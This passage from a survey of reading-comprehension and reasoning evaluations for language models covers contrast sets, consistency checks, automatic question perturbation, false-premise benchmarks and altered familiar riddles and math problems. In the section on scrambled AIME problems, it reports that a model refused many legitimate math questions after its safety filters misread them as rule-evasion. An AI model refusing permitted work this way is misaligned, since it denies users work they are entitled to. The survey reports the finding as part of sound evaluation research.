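BERT-large did much better than expected when the edit only reworded the negation and worse than expected when it changed what was negated. It apparently tended to give the same answer to both versions of a passage, which helps if the correct answer stays the same but hurts if it changes. Llama shows a milder form of this pattern. However, its accuracy in the table covers only the original passages, so it may also have fallen short on the scope edits because the edited passages were harder.

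The figures for the two language models come from asking each question in a separate chat. When Gill and colleagues put all four passages in one chat, the share of cases where Llama got all four right rose from 36.2% to 48.5%, and o3-mini's rose from 40.3% to 45.9%. Llama's accuracy on the original passages rose by only a point. Seeing the versions together probably made the changes easier for the models to detect. Separate chats are therefore a better test of how a model reads a single document, since a reader doesn't normally have a second version to compare it with.

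Models released in 2026 still make errors on negated questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asked models a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any other city would answer correctly. Among questions they had first answered correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48.0% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 only 60.3%. Otherwise, they repeated the answer that the negated question ruled out.

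When a question was negated, six smaller open models repeated their original answer more often if they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that models do not use what they know to work out which answer to exclude. But few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the "not" as a typo. The questions also came from tests of facts, logic and images, so the results are weak evidence of how often these models misread an ordinary "not" in a passage.

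### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that they can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one, because nobody can write every variant of a question. A model could pass both questions about the plants by picking the first genus when the question contains "more" and the second when it contains "less". This model would fail a third question with the names in the opposite order, but a model using some other rule might pass all three.

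The original shortcut can also still work on every question in a set. Suppose someone edited the bonobo passage so that the animal was "formerly called the dwarf ape". The correct answer would change, but a model that picks out the only animal in the ten paragraphs would copy the new name and answer both versions correctly.

A failed set is stronger evidence, as long as the reference answers are right. It shows that the model can't reliably do what the questions require, even when they differ only slightly from one it may have answered correctly. But it doesn't show whether the model skipped a reasoning step or got it wrong.

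### Answers that imply other answers

Contrast sets take people many hours to write. It takes less work to generate questions whose answers follow from an answer the model has already given. *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) does this for SQuAD with a program that turns a question and its answer into a statement, then generates a question about another part of the statement. From "When did Zhenjin die?" and the answer "1285", it produces "Who died in 1285?" One model answered the first question correctly but gave "Kublai", Zhenjin's father, as the answer to the second.

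Ribeiro and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had answered the original question correctly. They accepted any answer that shared a word with the implied one. Four models with F1 scores between 77.9 and 81.5 gave the implied answer 71 to 73% of the time. Unlike the consistency of a contrast set, this measure leaves out every group in which the first answer was wrong.

A model that answers "When did Zhenjin die?" by understanding the passage should almost always be able to answer "Who died in 1285?" as well. But these models did no better on the implied questions than would be expected from their scores on ordinary SQuAD questions, so a model that answered the first question correctly seems to have been little more likely to answer the second correctly.

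Bad questions are unlikely to be the cause of these errors. Ribeiro and colleagues gave workers the original question and answer without the passage, then asked them the implied question. The workers answered 95% of the implied questions, and 97% of those answers were correct. They answered only 4% of unrelated questions about the same passage. However, most SQuAD questions can be answered from one sentence, so the errors show that models read single facts unreliably, which would also undermine any longer chain of reasoning.

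Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, tested comparisons, including questions from HotpotQA. They used two rules:

- **Symmetry.** Reversing a comparison should reverse the answer. If El Nuevo Cojo and Golf Magazine are the two choices and Time Inc. owns only Golf Magazine, then El Nuevo Cojo is the one it does not own.
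- **Transitivity.** If a tsunami makes wood wetter and wetter wood weathers more, then a tsunami should lead to more weathering.

A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on HotpotQA scored 75.5 F1 on comparison questions when given only the paragraphs it needed, but it broke the symmetry rule in 65.2% of cases. For example, it named the film director B. Reeves Eason both when asked who had "more scope of profession" and when asked who had less. If the model had answered each version correctly about 75% of the time, with independent errors, it would have given the same name twice in about 37% of cases. The actual rate was much higher, which suggests that the model often ignored the word that reversed the question.

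RoBERTa did better on WIQA, a dataset about causes and effects. It broke the symmetry rule in 13.9% of cases and the transitivity rule in 10.0%. WIQA's training data included some questions related in these ways, whereas HotpotQA's had none.

Adding reversed questions to the training data cut RoBERTa's violations on HotpotQA from 65.2% to 6.3%, but raised its F1 only from 75.5 to 78.0. The model had learned to switch its answer when the question contained "not" or "less", but it was only slightly better at deciding which answer was right.

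Training can also improve a model on one kind of related question without helping much on others. After Ribeiro and colleagues trained the SQuAD models on implied questions from their program, the models gave the implied answer to 79–82% of new questions from the same program, compared with 71–73% before. On implied questions written by people, the models' scores rose only from 67–71% to 68–74%, and one model did not improve at all. A high score on related questions therefore means less if the model has trained on questions from the same source.

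### Agreement without a reference answer

Applying the symmetry rule doesn't require knowing the right answer, only checking that the two answers are opposites. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) proposes two more ways to check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other.

Hypothetical consistency is a model's ability to predict its own response. If a model names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best film of 2022, it should also predict that it would give that answer. To test this, researchers had a model continue a piece of text and then pick out its own continuation from five options, which also included the real continuation and those of three other models.

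Random guessing would give 20%. OpenAI's three smaller GPT-3 models did no better, and the largest scored 26 to 31% on Wikipedia text and 30 to 37% on everyday dialogue. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on dialogue but no more than 27.4% on Wikipedia. These scores may be too low, since two options could mean the same thing. The task also has little to do with reading a passage, because a model could combine two facts well without being able to recognise three words of its own writing.

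Compositional consistency is closer to multi-step reading. Like Jiang and colleagues' comparison of direct and step-by-step answers, it measures whether the final answer stays the same when the model's own answer to one step replaces that step in the question. For example, "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?" becomes "What is the runtime of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*?"

Chen and colleagues tested this on arithmetic and on GeoQuery, a set of questions about American geography that a model has to translate into database queries. For (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), they first asked for 2 × 3. If the model answered 6, they asked for 6 + (6 / 2) and compared the result with its answer to the whole expression. To count as consistent, the model also had to get the step right, so the scores do depend on a reference answer. The best models, including GPT-4, were consistent less than half the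 time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on GeoQuery. In 90% of the arithmetic failures, the model got the step right but gave two different final answers.

The two final answers had to match, but they didn't have to be correct. A model that correctly gives 6 for 2 × 3 and then gives 10 for both versions of the sum counts as consistent, even though the correct answer is 9. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy and compositional consistency rose together on arithmetic, but neither guarantees the other.

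## Tests that rewrite a question's reasoning steps

Contrast sets take hours to write because a person has to think of every change. A program can make some of the same changes if it has a decomposition, which is the question written out as an ordered list of steps. The program changes one step, such as finding the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller, and turns the new list back into a question about the same passage. A model that follows the steps should answer the new question correctly, and if it doesn't, researchers know which step the program changed.

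### From one question to another

Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, automated the whole process. One of their examples starts from the question "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" The program handles it in four stages:

1. It breaks the question into steps: find when Hughes-Donahue Gallery opened, find when Art Euphoric opened, and pick the earlier date. A language model does this after training on about 23,800 questions paired with their decompositions.
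2. It alters a step by a fixed rule. Here the last step no longer picks the earlier date but takes the difference between the two.
3. It writes a question to fit the new steps, using a second model trained on the same pairs in reverse. The result is "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?"
4. It works out the new answer. A third model, trained on simpler questions from SQuAD and BoolQ, looks up the two dates in the passage, and the program subtracts one from the other. If the dates were 1998 and 2003, the answer would be 5.

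The fourth stage sometimes fails, for example because the third model returns a name where the program needs a date. The program may still be able to set an answer constraint, a condition that any correct answer must meet. Here the answer must be a number, so "Art Euphoric" is wrong even though the right number is unknown.

The program writes this new question from the steps, without using the passage. The question makes sense only if Art Euphoric is the younger gallery.

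### The six alterations

The table gives an example of each alteration, with some of the wording shortened.

| Alteration | Original question | New question | How the program gets the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a yes/no comparison | How many teams did Kadeem Jack's league start with? | Did it start with more than two? | Compares the old answer with the number in the new question |
| Change the type of the last step | How many years after Madrugada's final concert did Sunday Driver become popular? | Did both happen in the same year? | A model answers each step |
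| Swap addition and subtraction | How many more native speakers does Hindi have than Kannada? | How many do they have in total? | Finds the two numbers behind the old answer |
| Turn "both" into "neither" | Do the plant groups Stenocereus and Pachypodium both include tree-like plants? | Do neither of them? | Changes "yes" to "no" |
| Reverse a comparison | Which is smaller in the county, the number of people or of households? | Which is larger? | Picks the other option |
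| Remove a step | How many adults live in Cunter, excluding seniors? | How many adults live in Cunter? | A model answers the remaining steps |

To swap addition and subtraction, the program searches the passage for two numbers whose sum or difference is the old answer. It stops without computing a new answer if it finds more than one such pair. It also stops if the old answer is below 10, because a small number may come from counting rather than arithmetic. Even then, it can often constrain the new answer. For example, the sum of two numbers of speakers can't be smaller than their difference, so if the question changes from asking for the difference to asking for the sum, the new answer must be at least as large as the old one.

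### How many questions, and how good

Geva and colleagues ran the program on DROP, HotpotQA and IIRC. In IIRC, the main paragraph holds only part of the information a question needs. Three workers then judged each of about 3,100 sampled questions, and a question counted as valid if at least two approved it.

| Dataset | New questions | Share of original questions altered | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
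| DROP | 61,231 | 63.5% | 85% |
| HotpotQA | 8,488 | 70.2% | 89% |
| IIRC | 2,450 | 45.1% | 90.3% |

On DROP, the workers approved as valid 97.2% of the questions with an added yes/no comparison, but only 55.1% of those whose last step was changed to a different type. False assumptions like the one about the galleries could partly explain the gap. Changing the last step produced only 85 DROP questions, so it had little effect on the overall results.

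To find the source of the errors, Geva and colleagues checked the decompositions behind some of the approved and rejected questions. Among the rejected questions, 75% to 83% of the decompositions were correct, so most of the errors arose later, when the program altered the steps, wrote the question or worked out the answer.

Workers took a median of 31 seconds to check a question, which the researchers estimate is about ten times faster than writing one by hand. Three people checked each question, which reduced the time saved.

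The 61,231 DROP questions are also less varied than their number suggests. Of these, 56,205 are added yes/no comparisons, partly because the program can make several from any question with a numerical answer.

### What happened to the scores

The main tests used two fine-tuned readers. TASE has separate components for copying text from the passage, counting, and adding or subtracting numbers. The researchers trained one version on DROP and another on IIRC. READER, trained on HotpotQA, either copies text or answers yes or no. All the models received only the text they needed to answer each question.

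The table shows their F1 scores. The unchecked sample has the same mix of alterations as the approved questions but still includes flawed questions. Each group scored for consistency contains an original question and all its altered versions.

| Model and dataset | Original questions | All new questions | Unchecked sample | Approved questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASE, DROP | 83.5 | 54.8 | 57.3 | 65.9 | 35.7% |
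| TASE, IIRC | 69.9 | 33.7 | 41.2 | 45.0 | 24.3% |
| READER, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 58.1 | 43.1% |

Flawed questions explain part of the fall in scores. On DROP, TASE scored 8.6 points higher on questions that people had approved than on the unchecked sample. That difference is about a third of the gap between its scores on the unchecked sample and on the original questions. For READER, the share is about an eighth. Both models still scored far below their usual level on the approved questions.

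The losses differed sharply by alteration. On DROP, TASE lost almost 50 points when the program removed a step and about 30 when it swapped addition and subtraction. READER did well when the program removed a step but lost 80 to 90 points on two kinds of generated yes/no question: the added comparisons and those that ask about "neither". UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering datasets, did at least as well with a step removed as on the original questions, but scored almost zero when the program swapped addition and subtraction.

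### Whether the models had skipped the steps

Geva and colleagues conclude that the models do not generalise to changes in the reasoning a question requires. TASE's results seem to support the stronger conclusion that the models never reasoned in steps at all. A model that can work out a town's adult population excluding seniors should also be able to find its adult population. TASE's results resemble Tang and colleagues' finding that models often answer a whole question correctly but miss one of its sub-questions.

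READER's results are weak evidence for that conclusion, because almost all of the 32-point drop in its average comes from two kinds of yes/no question. These make up about a third of the new HotpotQA questions, and READER lost 80 to 90 points on them, which lowers its average by 27 to 31 points. People approved about 98% of these yes/no questions, so restricting the test to approved questions doesn't remove the problem.

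READER must also have scored 20 or less on these questions, although guessing yes or no at random would give about 50. It was either not answering yes or no, or consistently choosing the wrong one. For the added comparisons, it seems more likely that READER was not answering yes or no. The program phrases many of them oddly, with openings such as "If Kadeem Jack is a player in a league", and HotpotQA's own yes/no questions are rarely about numbers. When the program changed the last step to produce a more natural yes/no question, READER answered yes or no at least 92% of the time. For "neither", READER could plausibly have been choosing the wrong answer consistently, because a model that ignores the word will repeat its original "yes" and be wrong whenever the answer is "no".

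UnifiedQA's results on DROP show how much the form of a question can matter. Further training on DROP raised its score on ordinary DROP questions from 28.2 to 33.9 but lowered its score on the new questions from 34.9 to 8.1. DROP has no yes/no questions, while more than 90% of the new ones are yes/no. The extra training probably made UnifiedQA stop answering yes or no, a change unrelated to how it reasons.

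The researchers avoided this problem with TASE by leaving the yes/no questions out of its DROP test. That left about 5,000 questions, two-thirds of them with a step removed. But another model produced the reference answers to the questions with a step removed, so TASE could lose points for a correct answer when that model was wrong. Overall, a model produced only 5.8% of the DROP answers, compared with 61.8% of the HotpotQA answers. But none of those DROP answers were to yes/no comparisons, so they covered about 70% of the questions TASE had to answer.

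Even so, bad reference answers can't account for a loss of almost 50 points, because workers approved 82.4% of the DROP questions with a step removed. UnifiedQA also did well on these questions, which suggests that they were not especially hard. TASE probably had trouble with simple questions. It was trained only on DROP, whose questions usually require counting or arithmetic, so it may have tried to calculate an answer that it only had to copy. That would be a serious weakness, but it wouldn't show how TASE had answered the longer question.

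Reversed comparisons give cleaner evidence because they keep the original question's form, their answers follow from a simple rule, and workers approved 90.2% of them on DROP. TASE's score dropped by 10 to 30 points on these questions, depending on the dataset. A model that had found and compared both numbers should have little trouble picking the other one, so some of TASE's original answers probably did not come from a real comparison.

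The constraints also showed that UnifiedQA tended to give small numbers on DROP. Its answer met the constraint in 83% of the cases with an upper limit but only 67.4% of those with a lower limit. Small numbers are useful guesses on this dataset, where the most common count is 2. An answer that breaks a constraint is wrong, but one that meets it may be wrong too. If the correct answer is 35, for example, 40 still meets the condition that the answer be at least 10.

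### Training on the new questions

Because the program needs no human help, Geva and colleagues could also use it to produce training data. For each alteration, they added new questions equal to at most 3%, 5% or 10% of the original training set. They kept whichever amount gave the best F1 on the generated test questions. Choosing the amount this way may have made the improvement look slightly larger than it was.

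| Model and dataset | F1 on original questions | F1 on new questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASE, DROP | 83.5 → 83.7 | 54.8 → 66.5 | 35.7% → 48.9% |
| TASE, IIRC | 69.9 → 68.8 | 33.7 → 72.4 | 24.3% → 48.2% |
| READER, HotpotQA | 82.2 → 82.7 | 49.9 → 81.9 | 43.1% → 56.4% |

Consistency rose by about 13 points for TASE on DROP and for READER, and by about 24 points for TASE on IIRC. It rose by only 1 to 4 points for UnifiedQA, which had already been trained on a wider range of questions. Scores on the original questions barely changed.

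READER now did almost as well on the new questions as on the old ones, and TASE did better on the new IIRC questions than on the originals. We would expect this quick recovery if the models had struggled mainly because the kind of question was unfamiliar.

Geva and colleagues also tested the retrained models on the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues had written by hand for DROP. Retraining had helped the models with questions altered by the program, but it barely changed their scores on these handwritten ones. TASE's score went from 60.4 to 61.1 F1, and UnifiedQA's from 30.0 to 29.6.

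Decompositions can still be useful for training. *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* (2022) describes a large set of artificial training questions built from them. Ordinary language models trained on these questions before DROP gained 5 to 8 F1 points, both on Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets and on the DROP questions from Break, Perturb, Build. Models specialised in handling numbers gained 4 to 7 points on the contrast sets and 2 to 8 on the Break, Perturb, Build questions. The results may differ from those of Geva and colleagues because they reused existing passages, in which the old shortcuts still worked, whereas the later project also generated new passages designed to be hard.

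### Adding a step for language models

Language models made it much easier to write altered questions, and researchers have often used these models to make questions longer. For example, *Benchmark Self-Evolving* (2024) describes a system that keeps the passage and generates either a different question about it or one that needs more steps.

*MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses templates to add a step to two-step questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The new step requires arithmetic, common sense or manipulating letters. For example, one template turns a question about when Louis XIV's father was born into one that asks for the date a week later. The father, Louis XIII, was born on 27 September 1601, so the answer is 4 October 1601. Other templates add a step such as finding the first letter of a person's name. The passage usually doesn't contain the new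 answer, so a model can't just copy it.

Short programs calculated the new answers from the old ones. This is more reliable than having another model read the passage, but any mistake in the old answer carries over. For example, MuSiQue accepts only Mike Medavoy as the founder of the company that distributed *UHF*, but the passage calls him a co-founder, so at least one other answer must be correct. Schnitzler and colleagues rejected so many MuSiQue questions of this kind that they kept only 34 of the 226 they considered. People checked and corrected the extended questions from all three datasets, leaving 1,118 in the final set. The researchers checked only a few of the calculated answers for each template.

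On a sample of 150 questions, people averaged an exact-match (EM) score of 84.3 when given the two paragraphs they needed. GPT-4 Turbo scored 73.3 at best, Llama-3-70B scored 59.2, and three smaller models scored between 11.3 and 30.5. The added reasoning step lowered GPT-4's score by up to 26 points and Mistral-7B's by up to 53.8. Examples of written reasoning raised GPT-4's score by as much as 23 points.

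Some of these losses have little to do with combining facts. Llama-3-70B failed some questions about how many letters repeat in a first name. Counting repeated letters is hard for language models because they process text in chunks rather than letters. GPT-4 had less trouble with the added steps, and in only 8% of cases failed every version of the question that included the new step.

The added step doesn't block the old shortcuts either. If the passage contains only one person's date of birth, a model can find that date and add a week without working out who Louis XIV's father was. Schnitzler and colleagues therefore asked the models six questions in all: the full question, the original two-step question, each of its two sub-questions, the added step alone, and the added step joined to the second original step.

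GPT-4 answered all six versions correctly for only 38.7% of the questions, and the researchers call only these cases perfect reasoning. This is a strict standard, since a model that got each version right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right about 38% of the time. GPT-4's figure comes from only 150 questions because running it on the full set would have cost too much.

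In another 28.7% of cases, GPT-4 answered the original two-step question correctly but missed at least one of its sub-questions. Schnitzler and colleagues call this shortcut reasoning, but strict scoring and missing context could account for some of these cases, as in the earlier tests of sub-questions. GPT-4 may also have memorized some of the answers, since the facts come from Wikipedia. On CofCA, where the facts are invented, GPT-4 missed a sub-question in a smaller share of the questions it answered correctly.

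Language models are less reliable when they have to write the extra step themselves. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo add steps to DROP questions, and one of the researchers judged only 53.1% of a sample valid. Outside annotators approved 78.1%. The valid extended questions were also easier than those written by people. OpenAI's o3-mini answered both the original and the extended question correctly for 76% of the generated pairs and 60% of the human-written ones. GPT-4o did so for 60% and 34%. But the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 F1 on the original questions in that sample, compared with 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions.

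### Letting a solver compute the answer

The main weakness of Break, Perturb, Build was that the new answers often came from a fallible model. Later projects calculated the answers exactly where possible. In *DARG* (2024), a language model draws the reasoning behind an existing question as a graph, and a program calculates the answer that the graph implies. If this differs from the known answer, the language model tries again. The check catches many faulty graphs before anyone alters them, although a faulty graph can still give the right answer by chance.

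Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, alter logic problems, which give some facts and rules in a short text and ask what follows. The researchers translate the text into logical notation and change one operator, such as "or" to "and". A solver computes the new answer exactly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites the affected sentence to match. In one example, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes "to the left". Unlike Geva and colleagues, they change the text, not the question.

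Some of these changes alter the answer and others don't, which provides a comparison that the earlier work lacked. If clumsy rewriting caused the drop in scores, both kinds of change should lower a model's score. On FOLIO, a dataset of logical arguments, changes that kept the answer the same raised or lowered accuracy by less than 6 points for all seven models. Changes that altered the answer lowered accuracy by 16 to 29 points for six models and by about 5 for the seventh. The losses were smaller on puzzles about putting objects in order, where no model lost more than 13 points.

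One explanation is that the models recognised the original problem and repeated its answer. On FOLIO, they gave the old answer in 16 to 42% of the cases where it was no longer correct. But FOLIO has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a model that chose between the two wrong ones at random would pick the old answer in half its errors. Qwen3-4B lost about 23 points but gave the old answer only 16% of the time. Thatikonda and colleagues attribute its losses to difficulty with the reasoning rather than to repeating the old answer. The problems with new answers may also have been harder, but nobody tested people on them to find out.

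Models' answers were also somewhat less stable than their average accuracy suggested. After one change that left the correct answer the same, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored about the same on FOLIO, but its answers switched between right and wrong on 16% of the changed problems. The models in these experiments had between 1 and 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

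### Putting a false premise into a step

Another way to alter a step is to make it impossible. Suppose the bonobo question asked for the former name of the *reptile* whose habitat the Lomako reserve protects. A reader who takes the first step finds that the reserve protects an ape and should object that the question is mistaken. A model that searches for the words "formerly called" will still answer "pygmy chimpanzee", because it doesn't check which animal the reserve protects.

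*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) applies this principle in 700 multi-step questions with false premises. The questions cover seven countries and ten areas of knowledge and draw mainly on Wikipedia. Models receive no passage and choose from several options, including "I do not know". Shafiei and colleagues found that leading language models of the time struggled to detect the false premises across countries, subjects and types of reasoning. Without a passage, though, a model may miss a false premise because it never learned the relevant fact. It can also choose "I do not know" because it lacks the answer, without noticing the false premise.

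*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by requiring the model to explain what is wrong. Each of its 889 questions has two to five steps, one of which contains a false premise, asks for something nobody knows, or leaves out necessary information. The defective step can be the first, the last or one in between. The models can search a copy of Wikipedia up to eight times, and the prompt contains no warning that a question may be faulty.

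The best of ten models from 2026, Qwen3.5-397B, identified the defect in 42.9% of the questions. All ten did best when the defect was in the last step. The table shows how often four of them identified it.

| Model | Defect in the first step | Defect in the middle | Defect in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.6% | 31.2% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.7% | 7.8% | 38.5% |
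| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.8% | 5.2% | 27.1% |

All the models did best when the defect was a false premise. But false premises make up 59% of both the middle-step and the last-step questions, so they can't explain the difference between those two columns. Xie, Sun and colleagues suggest that a plausible continuation hides an earlier defect. A defect in the last step is in the thing the question asks for, so a model is more likely to examine it.

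Only some of these failures are skipped steps. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if nothing were wrong, while the smaller Qwen3.6-27B used up its searches without answering in 54.8% of cases. Some models also found the evidence and ignored it. When a retrieved document revealed the defect, models still searched further and then gave an answer that depended on the faulty step in 16% to 42% of cases, depending on the model.

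The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the scores may understate what the models can do. But turning it on is unlikely to solve the problem completely. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that reasoning made models more accurate on questions that take a claim for granted, but also made their wrong answers more decisive. The more strongly a question presupposed a claim, the more often the models' answers agreed with it, whether or not it was true.

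When a question contains a false premise, a model's success reveals more about its reasoning than a failure does. When the models in HopRefusalBench declined to answer, they gave the right reason 85 to 98% of the time, depending on the model. A model that correctly explains what is wrong with a middle step has probably worked out the earlier steps, because the question doesn't include their answers. A model that answers anyway may have skipped the step, lacked the fact, or noticed the mistake and tried to be helpful.

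## Tests that alter familiar questions

Language models learn from much of the public web, which includes many test questions and their answers. A model that has seen a question in training may reproduce the answer without working it out, or repeat the usual method for solving such questions. This goes further than using a memorized fact instead of reading it in the passage, because the model has memorized the question itself.

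To test whether a model is recalling an answer instead of reasoning, researchers alter questions it probably knows. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no trick, and a model that still brings up the horse has probably recalled the original version.

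What such a test can show depends on the edit.

| Edit | Example | Does the remembered answer still work? | Does the remembered method still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword or reformat the question | Add typing errors or extra spaces | Yes | Yes |
| Change the numbers | Someone picks 50 kiwis instead of 44 | No | Yes |
| Change what the question requires | The cowboy leaves on Monday | No | No |

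A model that fails when a question is reworded is unreliable, but one that passes may still be answering from memory. Testing whether it follows the steps requires changing the steps needed to answer the question.

### Changes that keep the answer

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to standard tests of knowledge, logic and mathematics. They added typing errors, extra spaces or stray punctuation, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. Human and machine judges found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the crucial information.

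On six multiple-choice tests, the researchers recorded each model's worst result within each group of changes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the largest average loss, about 21 points, when the prompt had extra characters at its beginning and end. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to changes such as typing errors and spacing, and GPT-5 lost 9.3. These figures exaggerate the usual effect because they come from the worst change in each group. GPT-5 was also running with minimal reasoning.

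Paraphrasing lowered scores much less. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points, and none of the six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) lost more than 1.2. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.7. If the models had relied on memorising a question's exact wording, paraphrasing should have lowered their scores more than typing errors did, but for most of them it evidently lowered them less. They could still have matched a paraphrased question to one they had memorised, though, and the memorised answer would still have been correct.

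Written reasoning helped only slightly. Across the three most harmful word changes, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues' *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes much more drastic changes. It alters problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary school students, in 13 ways. One version reverses the order of the words, another alternates the letters of two problems, and a third writes the text up and down the columns of a grid. Where a change needs decoding, the prompt includes instructions for undoing it. The mathematics and the answer stay the same.

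Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with up to 54% for the five open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

The open-weight models performed fairly well when words were replaced with other words, and worst when words were split into separate letters. Two of them scored zero on some of the split-letter versions. Much of this loss probably came from models' usual difficulty with separate letters, not from the mathematics. Decoding also used up part of each model's 32,000-token limit, and running out counted as a failure. The results are therefore weak evidence that the open-weight models had memorised the problems. They also don't rule out memorisation by GPT-5.4, which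 could have decoded a problem and then recognised it.

In a second experiment without scrambling, the researchers asked models to solve several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on that problem when they had to solve others first. A model can therefore fail a long task because its earlier reasoning interferes with its later reasoning, even if it takes no shortcuts.

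### New numbers and irrelevant details

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It starts from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. Most of the 25 models they tested did better on the originals than on the new versions. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names, although GPT-4o lost very little. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

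Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the open-weight models. They accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, and found a statistically significant change in only 8 models. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. After the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Reliance on learned patterns seemed to be the best explanation in only two models.

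A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and with only 100 original problems, a loss of a few points is easy to miss. Most of the 25 models' scores moved in the same direction, but these aren't 25 separate pieces of evidence, because the models all answered the same problems. Smaller numbers in the originals would have helped all of them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details to math word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered the score of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by more than 65% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 63.0%.

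*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant details, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 problems. Scores fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then picked out the 117 problems in which the added detail clearly had no bearing on the answer. One, for example, adds that some of the boys being counted are brothers of some of the girls. On these 117 problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

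The improvement over the 2024 results comes mainly from removing ambiguous details rather than from progress since then, because GPT-4o was in the original study and also lost almost nothing on the filtered problems. This weakens the article's conclusion that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models.

The filter may have been too strict. It removed a problem that mentioned last month's sale price, which a careful reader would probably ignore. If GPT-5.5 excluded every detail that might mislead a model, the remaining problems would be easy by design. But a second model that checked the details kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and there was still no detectable loss, so the strict filter is less likely to explain the result. Models newer than these are unlikely to do worse on school arithmetic.

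### Riddles without the trick

Changing the numbers in a question leaves the method for solving it the same. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the method as well in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and altered a few words in each so that a literal reading gave the answer. One riddle asks how three girls can share one umbrella without getting wet, and the answer is that it isn't raining. In the altered version, the girls have three umbrellas on a rainy day, so each has her own.

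Each of nine models answered all 60 questions ten times. A hundred adults answered six questions each, three of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting unexpected answers as correct if they made logical sense.

| Reader | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
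| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Across both kinds of question, the models scored between 58.5% (DeepSeek V3.1) and 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), and people scored 65.8%, but the models found one kind harder and people found the other harder. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that was no longer there.

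Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking them to continue it word for word. The more accurately a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. This is good evidence of recall, because general skill at riddles would not explain why memorization helped with the original but hurt with the altered version.

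But a model that has memorized a riddle won't necessarily give the original answer to an altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet Gemini answered more than twice as many altered riddles correctly as Claude.

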